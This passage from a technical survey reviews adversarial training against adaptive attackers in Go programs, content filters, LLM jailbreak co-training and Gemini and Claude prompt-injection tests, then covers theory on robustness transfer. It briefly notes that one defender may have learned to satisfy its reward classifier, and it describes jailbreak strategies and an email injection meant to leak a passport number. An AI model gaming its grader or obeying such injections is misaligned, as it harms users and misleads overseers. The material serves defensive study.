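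An attacker of this kind learns by playing a frozen copy of the program. It can run the program's network on any position but cannot access the weights. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers this way against two adversarially trained versions of KataGo.

KataGo's developer created the first version by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions that showed the ring attack. The share was 0.08% when this began in December 2022 and later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.

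Tseng and colleagues built the second version over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the program on a mix of ordinary practice games and games against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved program. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against, unless it had almost no time to search.

Both defences would have appeared to work if tested only against those old attackers. The table shows the results against newly trained attackers. The last column gives the attacker's training compute as a percentage of the program's.

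| Program | Visits per move | Attacker's wins (%) | Attacker's compute (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 2022 | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| No defence, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72 | 10 |
| Ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47 | 13 |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 | 13 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds | 512 | 81 | 5 |
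| Nine rounds | 4,096 | 59 | 26 |
| Nine rounds | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |

All the attackers in the table used a ring again, with a different shape or different stones inside it. A human player can defend against every version in much the same way. The programs had trained on many examples of the ring attack without learning the general rule, so their robustness did not carry over even to other attacks in the same family.

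Another attacker instead got the December 2023 program to give away two stones for nothing, in a position where the rules against repetition stopped the program from taking one back. This attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but far fewer when the program searched further.

Adversarial training gave partial protection. The undefended program lost 72% of games even with ten million visits, while the nine-round program lost 42% with 65,536. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine-round program also became a weaker player, losing 66% of its games to the undefended version when both used 4,096 visits.

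The compute percentages understate how much compute the attacks needed relative to the defence, because each program's total includes learning to play Go. The nine rounds added about 6,600 GPU-days to the 21,700 used to train the original program. The attacker that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits took about 7,300 GPU-days in total, slightly more than the defence, while the one that won 81% at 512 visits took only 1,400.

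Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a vision transformer to test whether KataGo's convolutional network caused the weakness. At 65,536 visits, the new program still lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker. They suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that practises only against itself may never meet the strategies that would expose its mistakes.

### How long people need to find a failure

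When attackers eventually succeed against every version of a system, how long they take is more informative than whether they succeed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured this time in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, a study at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They trained a fairly small classifier to filter the output of a language model that continues stories. The classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt.

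Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the filter missed, GPT-3 paraphrased them, and the researchers trained the filter on the results. In the last round, contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the filter's injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The researchers then timed contractors as they attacked the original and final filters. The table gives the average minutes per new failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

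| | Original filter | Adversarially trained filter |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training doubled the time contractors needed to break the filter, with or without the attack tool. It didn't hurt performance on ordinary stories, where both the original and trained filters missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. But a contractor using the tool broke the trained filter in 26 minutes, compared with 20 minutes to break the original by hand. Better attack software can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a defence that doubles an attacker's work.

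Most failures that worked against the trained filter also worked against the earlier ones, so most came from old weaknesses that adversarial training hadn't fixed rather than new ones it had created. The trained filter's failures seemed somewhat less serious, but that judgement comes from one researcher who rated ten examples per filter. The contractors tended to write borderline cases. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they got more blatant injuries past the filter, so the times in the table may measure these contractors' performance better than that of a skilled and determined attacker.

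### Training the attacker and defender together

If attackers adapt, a developer can let an artificial attacker adapt during training. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, started with a model that already had the Circuit Breaker defence. Their attacker was a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model supplied with strategies from ten papers on jailbreaking. Each round had four steps:

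1. The attacker studies its failed prompts and proposes new strategies.
2. It tries them on the defender, and two other models judge the answers.
3. The researchers fine-tune the attacker on its successes.
4. They train the defender to refuse the successful prompts, mixing in ordinary conversations to keep it helpful.

They ran two rounds. The table shows the percentage of 100 new harmful requests for which at least one of eight attempts succeeded. The last column gives results for a separate model, trained with latent adversarial training, that none of the attackers had practised against.

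| Attacker | Original defender | Defender after round 1 | Defender after round 2 | Latent-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55 | not tested | not tested | 39 |
| After round 1 | 73 | 4 | not tested | 57 |
| After round 2 | not tested | 9 | 7 | 60 |

The abstract highlights a drop in the attack success rate from 73% to 7%, but the 7% comes from an attacker that had trained against the previous defender and had not adapted to the final one. Adapting to the current defender had raised the success rate from 55% to 73% in the first round and from 4% to 9% in the second. The second round of defence training lowered it only from 9% to 7%, a difference of two requests in 100 that could be due to chance.

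Wang and colleagues tested the final defender on five attacks from outside the loop. Three of them never worked even on the original defender, and the success rate of a fourth fell from 3.75% to 1.25%. The only demanding test was Simple Adaptive Attack, whose success rate fell from 100% to 96% after one round and to 38% after two. That is substantial progress, but the 100% is doubtful because a language-model judge counted most of those attempts as failures, while a rule-based judge did not.

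The latent-trained model shows the danger of relying on fixed attacks. Four of the five outside attacks never succeeded against it, and the fifth succeeded 11.25% of the time. But the attacker from the first round succeeded on 57% of requests, even though it had learned its strategies against a different model.

After the first round, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter attacker succeeded against the original defender only 8% of the time, compared with 73% for the reasoning model. The attacker changed its methods as the defender improved. Fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of successful strategies in the first round to less than 5% in the second, when technical language and indirect questions became the most common.

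*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trained both the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning, switching between them every 15 steps. The defender earned a reward for safe answers and lost some of it for refusing harmless requests. In the main outside tests, established attacks could search against the finished defender, which was not the case for the 7% figure in *Lifelong Safety Alignment*. The table gives the attacks' success rates (%) on 320 harmful requests. AutoDAN-Turbo is a version of AutoDAN that collects successful strategies and reuses them.

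| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, original | Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC | Llama-3.1-8B, original | Llama-3.1-8B, MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain requests) | 25.6 | 13.4 | 26.7 | 16.9 |
| GCG | 43.9 | 11.3 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 25.3 | 37.2 | 20.9 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 35.6 | 45.9 | 24.7 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 24.4 | 34.7 | 20.3 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 54.7 | 59.7 | 26.6 |

Training made the model more robust to every outside attack, but much less so than to the attacker it trained against. On a different set of requests, MAGIC's own attacker succeeded 58% of the time against the original Qwen model and 9% against the trained one. An untrained attacker succeeded slightly more often against the trained model, at 10.5%, so the model had learned to resist MAGIC's attacker in particular.

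The searches behind these figures were short, with three rounds of revision for PAIR and TAP and 50 steps for GCG, so an attacker who searched longer would probably succeed more often. On Llama, asking the original model to check its own answers worked almost as well as MAGIC. By my average of the five attacks, the attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 24.7% with the self-check and to 21.2% with MAGIC.

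The measured failure rate also depends on the judge. The trained Qwen model failed on 1.9% of the plain requests according to Qwen3Guard, the safety classifier that supplied the rewards during training, but on 13.4% according to GPT-4o. For the original model, the two judges' rates were nearly equal (25.0% and 25.6%). The defender may therefore have become safer while also learning what Qwen3Guard accepts.

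Multi-turn conversations remained a serious weakness. Wen and colleagues tried ten prepared attack plans for each of 158 harmful requests. Another model carried out each plan and responded to the model under attack. At least one plan worked for 94.9% of requests against the original Qwen model and 85.4% against the trained one.

The adapting attacker seems to have helped mainly by reducing over-refusal. A defender trained only on plain requests, without any attacker, complied with 12.7% of a fixed set of jailbreaks, compared with 19.8% for MAGIC. But it answered only 49.6% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, compared with 96.8% for MAGIC.

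### Deployed systems

Prompt injection is a practical danger for AI agents, which read emails and web pages that strangers can write. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models against it. In a typical test, a user asks for a summary of an email that contains hidden instructions to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The attack succeeds only if the model makes the right function call with the right number, so success is almost as easy to judge as a win in Go.

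The developers trained Gemini 2.5 on thousands of successful injections, each paired with a response that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked. They then ran three attacks from scratch against the new model. Beam search finds strings of random-looking text, while TAP and actor-critic generate ordinary language. Training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Each cell gives the attack's success rate (%) against Gemini 2.0, then Gemini 2.5.

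| Attack | Email | Calendar |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8 / 53.6 | 100 / 94.6 |
| Actor-critic | 66.2 / 40.8 | 96.8 / 59.6 |
| Beam search | 74.8 / 4.2 | 98.6 / 0 |

The improvement carried over fully to the calendar tool against two of the three attacks, but barely against TAP. The model looked much more robust against a fixed set of 1,799 prompts that the developers had optimised against Gemini 2.0. Those prompts' success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but they covered five tools, so part of the gap between 18% and 94.6% may come from the choice of tool. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

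The training and test attacks came from the same three algorithms, so these results show transfer to new prompts and a new tool but don't test transfer to a new kind of attack. Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in ways other than adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater ability made it easier to attack in ordinary language, which would hide some of the benefit of adversarial training.

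In the calendar test, telling the model not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate more than adversarial training did. With this instruction, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. The instruction would also block sharing that the user wants, and Shi and colleagues think it may fail against more complex attacks. They recommend adversarial training as one of several layers of defence.

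Their experiments also show why testers should keep using the old attacks. When three attacks were tested against eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, the adaptive version of the attack succeeded at least as often as the fixed version in 16 of 24 cases. It succeeded less often in the other eight, probably because of something like gradient masking. The higher of the two success rates is therefore the better estimate of the risk.

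More recent figures from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show lower success rates, but the rates rise sharply with repeated attempts. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an article in The Decoder, reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The lower actual figures suggest that some targets are easy to break while others resist attacks almost indefinitely.

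Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with additional safeguards. In a web browser, the success rate before safeguards was about 31%.

Its successor did better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the attack success rate fell from 5.5% to 2.0% in a more general Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts. These figures describe whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Even for attacks like those in the browser test, the true success rate could be about 2%. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), writing about a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts had failed, agrees that training now makes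 prompt injection much harder. But he still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

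## What has been proved about transfer

A theorem can cover every attack or task of a stated kind, including those nobody has tried, but it needs assumptions that experiments don't. Adversarial training provably helps with new tasks under some assumptions. Other assumptions imply that it must lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, or that no classifier can resist both of two kinds of attack. Most of the proofs concern linear models or artificial data.

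### Features that several tasks share

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, study a miniature version of fixed-feature transfer. There are T source tasks, each with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. An input x in task t is a list of p numbers:

x = y · μₜ + noise, with μₜ = B aₜ

The table of numbers B is the same for every task and picks out r directions among the p dimensions, where r is much smaller than p. The list aₜ describes how task t uses those directions, and its length is the strength of the task's signal. Anyone who knew B would have to learn only r numbers for a new task instead of p. The procedure has three steps:

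1. For each source task, fit a linear classifier β of length at most 1.
2. Find the r directions that best summarise the T classifiers.
3. Keep those directions fixed and fit the new task on a small number of examples.

Adversarial training changes only the first step. The loss is −y(β · x), so an L2 attacker with budget ε adds exactly ε‖β‖₂ to it. The average of y · x over a task's training data, m, estimates μₜ. Ordinary training gives β = m/‖m‖. Adversarial training gives the same β if ‖m‖ is larger than ε, and β = 0 if it is smaller, so it removes only the tasks with weak signals.

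This helps because every m contains about the same amount of noise. The noise tilts β about a tenth as far in a task with a signal of 10 as in a task with a signal of 1, but ordinary training weights both classifiers equally when estimating the shared directions. Adversarial training with ε = 5 keeps only the reliable classifiers.

For the theorem, Deng and colleagues assume that a fixed share of the tasks have signals of strength about A, that the rest have strength about 1, and that the strong tasks between them cover all r directions. They also need ε to lie between the two strengths. With high probability, the loss on the new task then exceeds the best possible loss by at most a constant times

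α √((r + log n)/n′) + (1/A) √(r²p/(nT))

where n is the number of examples per source task, n′ the number for the new task, and α the strength of the new task's signal. The bound for ordinary training is the same without the factor 1/A. Adversarial training improves only the second term, the error in the shared directions. The first term, which comes from having few target examples, stays the same.

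The result matches two facts about image networks. Source accuracy falls while transfer improves, and transfer is best at an intermediate budget ε. In the result, the first happens because a classifier of zero is useless on its own source task, and the second because a budget larger than every task's signal would remove all the tasks.

Training against an L∞ attacker instead shrinks every entry of m towards zero by ε and sets entries with magnitude below ε to zero, which removes noise from inputs the task doesn't use. If each task uses only about s of the p inputs, the √p in the bound becomes s log(T + p). For an ImageNet-sized input with s = 10, √p is 388 and the logarithm is about 12, so the bound improves roughly threefold, ignoring constants. With 10,000 inputs, the logarithm cancels nearly all of the gain.

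Both theorems compare upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove a smaller error. Deng and colleagues do prove that ordinary training is close to optimal in the general case, so adversarial training can't improve on it much there. The gain depends on tasks of unequal strength or on unused inputs.

In this model the attack is identical to a penalty of ε‖β‖, so a developer could get the same benefit without an attacker by adding the penalty directly. Letting strong tasks count for more, by not rescaling m to length 1, should also give much of the L2 benefit. The theorem therefore supports the smoothing explanation at least as well as any explanation specific to adversarial examples.

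Deng and colleagues also ran an experiment on real images, which tests the conclusion but not the mechanism, since ImageNet is a single task with many classes. They trained a ResNet-18 on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted a new last layer for CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 73.0% after ordinary training and 82.8% after adversarial training. They then labelled the other nine-tenths of ImageNet with an ordinary network's guesses and trained on everything, which raised the two figures to 78.8% and 87.8%. So adversarial training still helped after a large increase in data. But these comparisons used enlarged CIFAR images, on which robust networks always look best.

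### Shifted data as a weak attack

Suppose that blur, a new camera or some other shift moves every input by at most r. An attacker allowed to move each input by up to r could make the same changes, so the average loss on the shifted data can't exceed the average loss under the worst such attack.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, build a theorem on this observation. They measure a shift by the Wasserstein distance. In its strictest form, two sets of data are within r of each other if their inputs can be paired so that no pair is more than r apart. Suppose that changes of up to 2r, measured by the L∞ norm, alter the loss on the training inputs by at most c on average. Then, with probability at least 1 − θ, the worst loss on any data within r of the original differs from the training loss by at most

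c + M √( [(2d)^(2D/r² + 1) · log 2 + 2 log(1/θ)] / n )

M is the largest possible loss, d the number of values in an input, D the largest L1 distance between two inputs, and n the number of training examples. The first term comes from the comparison with an attacker. The second arises because the model is known to be robust only around the training inputs, and new inputs may lie elsewhere. The large power reflects the number of small regions needed to cover all the places where new inputs could lie.

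For real images, that power is extremely large. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and D can be nearly that large, since it can approach the distance from a black picture to a white one. With r = 8/255, the power has about 24 million digits, and n would have to be even larger before the bound fell below M. The idea behind the first term is sound, but the complete bound gives no information about an image classifier.

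Yi and colleagues also prove that adversarial training can find a model robust enough for the theorem, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T training steps, apart from logarithmic factors. They assume that the loss has a single peak within the attacker's budget and that training can't get stuck at a poor solution, but either assumption can fail for a real network.

A further theorem covers pre-training. If a model has a loss of at most e on all data within r of its pre-training data, then on all data within r of the new task's data its loss is at most

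e + 2M · TV

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Since no loss exceeds M, the bound is empty once TV reaches one half. ImageNet and CIFAR pictures hardly overlap, so it doesn't cover the usual transfer experiment. It also describes the model before fine-tuning, which may undo the robustness.

The experiments are more informative than the bounds. Yi and colleagues trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them at the highest level of corruption.

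| Training | Clean (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Fog (%) | Low contrast (%) | Mean of 15 corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.82 | 34.75 | 67.03 | 36.83 | 57.75 |
| L2 attacks | 94.93 | 70.39 | 51.08 | 19.49 | 71.00 |
| L∞ attacks | 93.48 | 80.18 | 41.00 | 16.10 | 73.78 |

The losses on fog and low contrast are consistent with the theory, because heavy fog changes pixel values by much more than the training budget. But they show that we can infer little about shifts larger than r from a guarantee within r.

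Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one kind of text, such as telephone conversations, and tested it on another, such as letters. Training with L2 perturbations of the embeddings beat ordinary training in six of eight tests, and training with L∞ perturbations beat it in seven. Most gains were between 1 and 3 points. Adversarial pre-training on images helped less. A network pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned normally on CIFAR-10 averaged 69.69% accuracy on corrupted images after ordinary pre-training and about 70.7% after adversarial pre-training.

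### New tasks learned from a prompt

The strongest theorem in favor of transfer concerns in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. If robustness transferred in this setting, a developer could run adversarial training once and use the model on many tasks.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, took the first step towards proving that robustness can transfer to new tasks. In each of their training tasks, one input always matches the answer and the others predict it only weakly, but the reliable input differs between tasks. A linear classifier trained against attacks on the third task uses only input 3, which is one of the weak, fragile inputs in the seventh, and no fixed linear classifier can be robust on every task. A more flexible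 rule, which takes the sign of whichever input is furthest from zero, works on all of them as long as the attacker changes no input by more than a half. Kumano and colleagues showed that a transformer with a single attention layer can learn to emphasise the reliable inputs of a task it has never seen, provided the fragile ones don't vastly outnumber them.

The guarantee covers only the average margin, where an input's margin is how far its score falls on the correct side of the decision boundary. This average can be positive even when the model misclassifies most inputs. For example, if one input has a margin of 10 and nine have margins of −1, the average is 0.1 but the accuracy is 10%.

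Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves a result about accuracy itself, for transformers with many layers. Each input is

x = y · U a

where a is a list of d numbers drawn from a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and U is a random rotation that differs from task to task. The model sees N unattacked examples with their answers, then one input that an attacker has moved by an L2 distance of up to b, where b is less than the length of μ. The transformer is linear, meaning that it lacks the softmax step that normally rescales attention.

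To see what the model has to learn, take two components and ignore the rotation. The first has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The second has a mean of only 0.1 but a variance of 0.01. Each is one standard deviation from zero, so they are equally informative without an attack. The most accurate ordinary classifier divides each mean by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. The best robust classifier uses the weights

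(Σ + τI)⁻¹ μ

where I is the identity matrix. In this example that means dividing each mean by its variance plus τ, a number that grows with the attacker's budget. For a budget of 0.51, τ is about 1 and the weights are about 0.5 and 0.1.

| Classifier | Weights | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 1 and 10 | 92 | 1 |
| Best robust | 0.5 and 0.1 | 85 | 69 |

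The ordinary classifier relies on the low-noise second component, which a small perturbation can reverse, while the robust classifier relies on the component with the large mean.

Kumano proves that after adversarial pre-training on T tasks, the model's error under attack on a new task exceeds the lowest error any classifier could achieve by at most a constant times

1/√T + 1/N

with high probability. Both terms have to shrink. The pre-training tasks teach the model how much to discount quiet components, and the examples in the prompt reveal how the new task is rotated. Standard pre-training leaves a fixed gap from the best possible error, even with unlimited tasks and examples, because it leads to the ordinary weights. The exception is when all the components that carry signal have the same variance. Adding τ then changes only the length of the weights, so the ordinary and robust classifiers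 agree.

The proof also requires the model to have enough layers. Each additional layer can multiply by the examples' covariance Σ once more, so L layers can build weights from μ, Σμ, Σ²μ, up to Σᴸ⁻¹μ. The robust weights are a combination of the first r of these, where r is the number of different variances among the components that carry signal. So r layers are enough, though fewer sometimes suffice. In a simulation with r = 10, ten layers essentially reached the best possible error, and two layers came close.

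Adversarial pre-training still lowers clean accuracy, and Kumano proves that this loss persists even with unlimited data. It can also require longer prompts. In Kumano's analysis, ordinary prediction needs one example to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error, while robust prediction needs a number of examples that grows with √d to come equally close.

The "unseen" tasks differ from the training tasks only by a rotation. They share the same mean and covariance, and the attacker has the same norm and budget, so the right value of τ never changes. The theorem doesn't cover tasks with different variances or new kinds of attack. Kumano's experiments go further than the proof, showing that six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention learned to separate pairs of image classes, none of which had appeared in pre-training.

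| Pre-training | Tiny ImageNet, clean / attacked (%) | Caltech-256, clean / attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.4 / 27.6 | 78.0 / 23.8 |
| Adversarial | 67.0 / 52.8 | 74.6 / 62.4 |

This is direct evidence that robustness can carry over to new classes without new adversarial examples. But two-class problems are easy, and nobody has tried this at the scale of current foundation models.

### Why ordinary accuracy can fall

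The loss of clean accuracy has two proven causes, one of which more data can cure.

The incurable trade-off arises in a problem that Tsipras and colleagues analysed, where each example has one strong feature that is right 95% of the time and many weak ones. The attacker can shift every weak feature just far enough to make it look like the opposite class. Without an attack, the examples whose strong feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 are the 5% of class −1 in which the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, the examples that look like this are the 95% of class +1 in which the strong feature is right. A classifier can't tell the two groups apart, so to gain 95 points of accuracy on class +1 under attack, it must lose 5 points on class −1 without an attack.

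The exchange rate is therefore 95 to 5, or 19 to 1. If a classifier's ordinary error is q, its accuracy under attack is at most

q · p/(1 − p)

where p is how often the strong input is right. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 99.9% accurate at most 1.9%. The argument covers every classifier, linear or not, and unlimited training data. But it depends on an attacker strong enough to reverse all the weak inputs, and on a strong input that is sometimes wrong. People recognise attacked photographs almost perfectly, so for real images a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist.

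Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* that adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy even when a model could be both accurate and robust. When training data are limited, many models fit them, and adding altered inputs with correct answers can lead training to a worse one.

For example, suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂ − x₃, and training picks the weights with the smallest L2 norm that fit the data. The only training input is (1, 1, 0), with the answer 2, so the weights are (1, 1, 0). An attacker changes the input to (1, 2, 1). The true answer is still 2, but the model predicts 3. Training on both inputs gives the weights (4/3, 2/3, −2/3), which fit both exactly.

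The new weights can give worse predictions than the old ones, even though they look closer to the truth. The old model's only mistake was to ignore x₃, but now the weight on every input is off by a third. If x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 9 and x₃ has a variance of 1, the average squared error rises from 1 to (9 + 9 + 1)/9, or about 2.1. The true rule makes no errors with or without the attack, and the program would find it with one more independent training example.

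Experiments support both causes. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped when data was scarce and hurt when it was plentiful, the opposite of what a pure shortage of data would produce. But Kaufmann and colleagues tested an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network that had almost the same clean accuracy as an ordinary one after training on a very large set of generated images. More data seems able to remove most of the accuracy loss, at least at small perturbation budgets.

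### Two attacks that no classifier can resist together

Tramèr and Boneh used the same problem to study the case where the attacker has a choice. Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the right answer and a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but the mean of their sum is three standard deviations from zero, so the sum gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

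An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 shifts the mean of every weak input from 0.03 to −0.03, so on average they all favor the wrong label. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 flips the strong input between +1 and −1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The table gives accuracy under exactly these two changes.

| Classifier | L∞ change (%) | L1 change (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the strong input | 95 | 5 | 100 |
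| Adds up the weak inputs | 0.1 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Always answers +1 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

For every classifier, the accuracies under these two fixed changes add up to 100%. An input from class +1 after the L∞ change looks exactly like an input from class −1 after the L1 change, since both have a strong part typical of +1 and weak parts typical of −1. Whatever the classifier answers, it is right about one and wrong about the other. Real attackers may do better than these fixed changes, so the two accuracies under attack add up to at most 100%, an average of at most 50%.

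Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L∞ noise combined with small rotations and shifts of the image. In their model, a shift can hide the strong input among the weak ones. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of positions the strong input can move to. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give N = 49.

Results are better on real images. The table shows results for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 2,000/255. In the last column, the attacker may use whichever attack works on each image.

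| Training | Clean (%) | L∞ (%) | L1 (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L∞ attacks | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 attacks | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| The more damaging attack for each image | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on L1 attacks alone raised accuracy under L∞ attacks from zero to 53.4%. That network's accuracies under the two attacks add up to almost 120%, which would be impossible in the artificial problem. The network trained on both attacks lost 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy on each, a much smaller trade-off than the one in the theorem.

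The trade-off was severe on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Networks trained on one attack type each reached 91.1% accuracy against L∞ attacks, 78.5% against L1 and 71.8% against L2, but the best network trained on all three reached only 52.4% when the attacker could choose among them. Part of the reason was gradient masking. The L∞-trained network had learned to ignore pixel changes below 0.3, the largest change allowed in training. Because most of a digit image is black, the gradient is nearly useless to an L2 attacker at the start. The network kept 78.1% accuracy against projected gradient descent, but only 14.0% against an attack that doesn't use gradients. Adversarial training can therefore cause gradient masking that the developer didn't intend.

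A model that resists each of two attacks may not resist a mixture of them. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for linear classifiers, mixing two kinds of norm-limited noise in proportion doesn't make an attack stronger, but mixing L∞ noise with rotation can. Results were similar for CIFAR-10 networks, where mixing L∞ and L1 noise lowered accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%, while mixing L∞ noise with rotation lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0%.

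### A bound for an attack the developer has not seen

These impossibility results leave open when robustness to one attack does extend to another. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* gives a sufficient condition. Let S be the set of changes used in training and T a larger set that contains it. Split the network into a feature extractor h and a final classifier g. The variation of h under T is the largest distance between the features of any two versions of an input that T allows, averaged over inputs:

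V(h, T) = average over x of [ maximum over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

The loss under the unseen attack is then at most

loss under T ≤ loss under S + ρσ · V(h, T)

where ρ is the most the loss can change when the final scores move by one unit, and σ is the most the scores can change when the features do. The argument is short:

1. The worst version of an input under S is also one of the versions that T allows.
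2. Its features therefore lie within the variation of those of the worst version under T.
3. Multiplying that distance by σ and then ρ limits the difference in loss.

The bound for continual training had the same form, but measured how far each attack moves the scores from those of the clean image.

A developer can't measure V(h, T) without knowing T. The paper therefore uses an "expansion function" s to limit variation under the unseen attack in terms of variation under the training attack: V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h the network could learn. If such a function exists, the developer can lower the limit by reducing V(h, S), which is measurable, and this is why the paper penalizes variation.

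For a single linear feature, h(x) = w · x, we can work out the function. With ImageNet-sized images, an L2 budget of 3 and an L∞ budget of 4/255, if the developer trains on L2 attacks and T adds the L∞ ones, the variation can grow by a factor of at most √150,528 × (4/255)/3, which is about 2. If the developer trains on L∞ attacks and T adds the L2 ones, the factor can be as high as 3/(4/255), or about 191. This happens when h depends on a single pixel, the kind of classifier that L∞ training favours in the simplest examples. For this pair, a small variation under L2 attacks therefore gives a much better guarantee than a small variation under L∞ attacks, which is consistent with the better results of L2 training on ImageNet-UA.

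Deep networks may have no useful expansion function. A flexible enough network can keep its features constant within S and change them abruptly just outside. Its variation is then zero under S but large under T, and because s must give zero at zero, no s can bound the variation under T. The MNIST network that ignored changes below 0.3 came close to this. It classified 91.1% of images correctly under the attack it had trained on, but only 12.1% under L1 attacks and 11.3% under L2, about the same as an ordinary network. If S contains only the clean input, every network has zero variation under S, so the bound gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce robustness.

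### Testing the assumptions

None of the theorems covers a new task and a new attack together, although a deployed model may well face both. They also assume that each input is a list of numbers, which the attacker can change only by a limited amount. A jailbreak that rewrites a whole request doesn't fit this assumption, so the proofs have little bearing on the experiments with language models, apart from those that perturb embeddings or activations.

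Experiments on images show the improvement in transfer that the positive theorems predict, but they don't support the theorems' account of its cause. Utrera and colleagues found the largest gains when target data were scarce, which is the best-established pattern in image transfer. The bound of Deng and colleagues doesn't explain this pattern, because adversarial training improves the shared directions by the same amount however few target examples there are, and scarce data only make the other term in the bound larger.

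Deng and colleagues' L2 result requires source tasks of unequal difficulty, and researchers could still test this central prediction. They could divide ImageNet into many two-class tasks, choose one group of equally easy tasks and another that varies widely in difficulty, and compare the benefit of adversarial training in each. If the gain were the same size in both groups, something other than the theorem's mechanism would be producing it.
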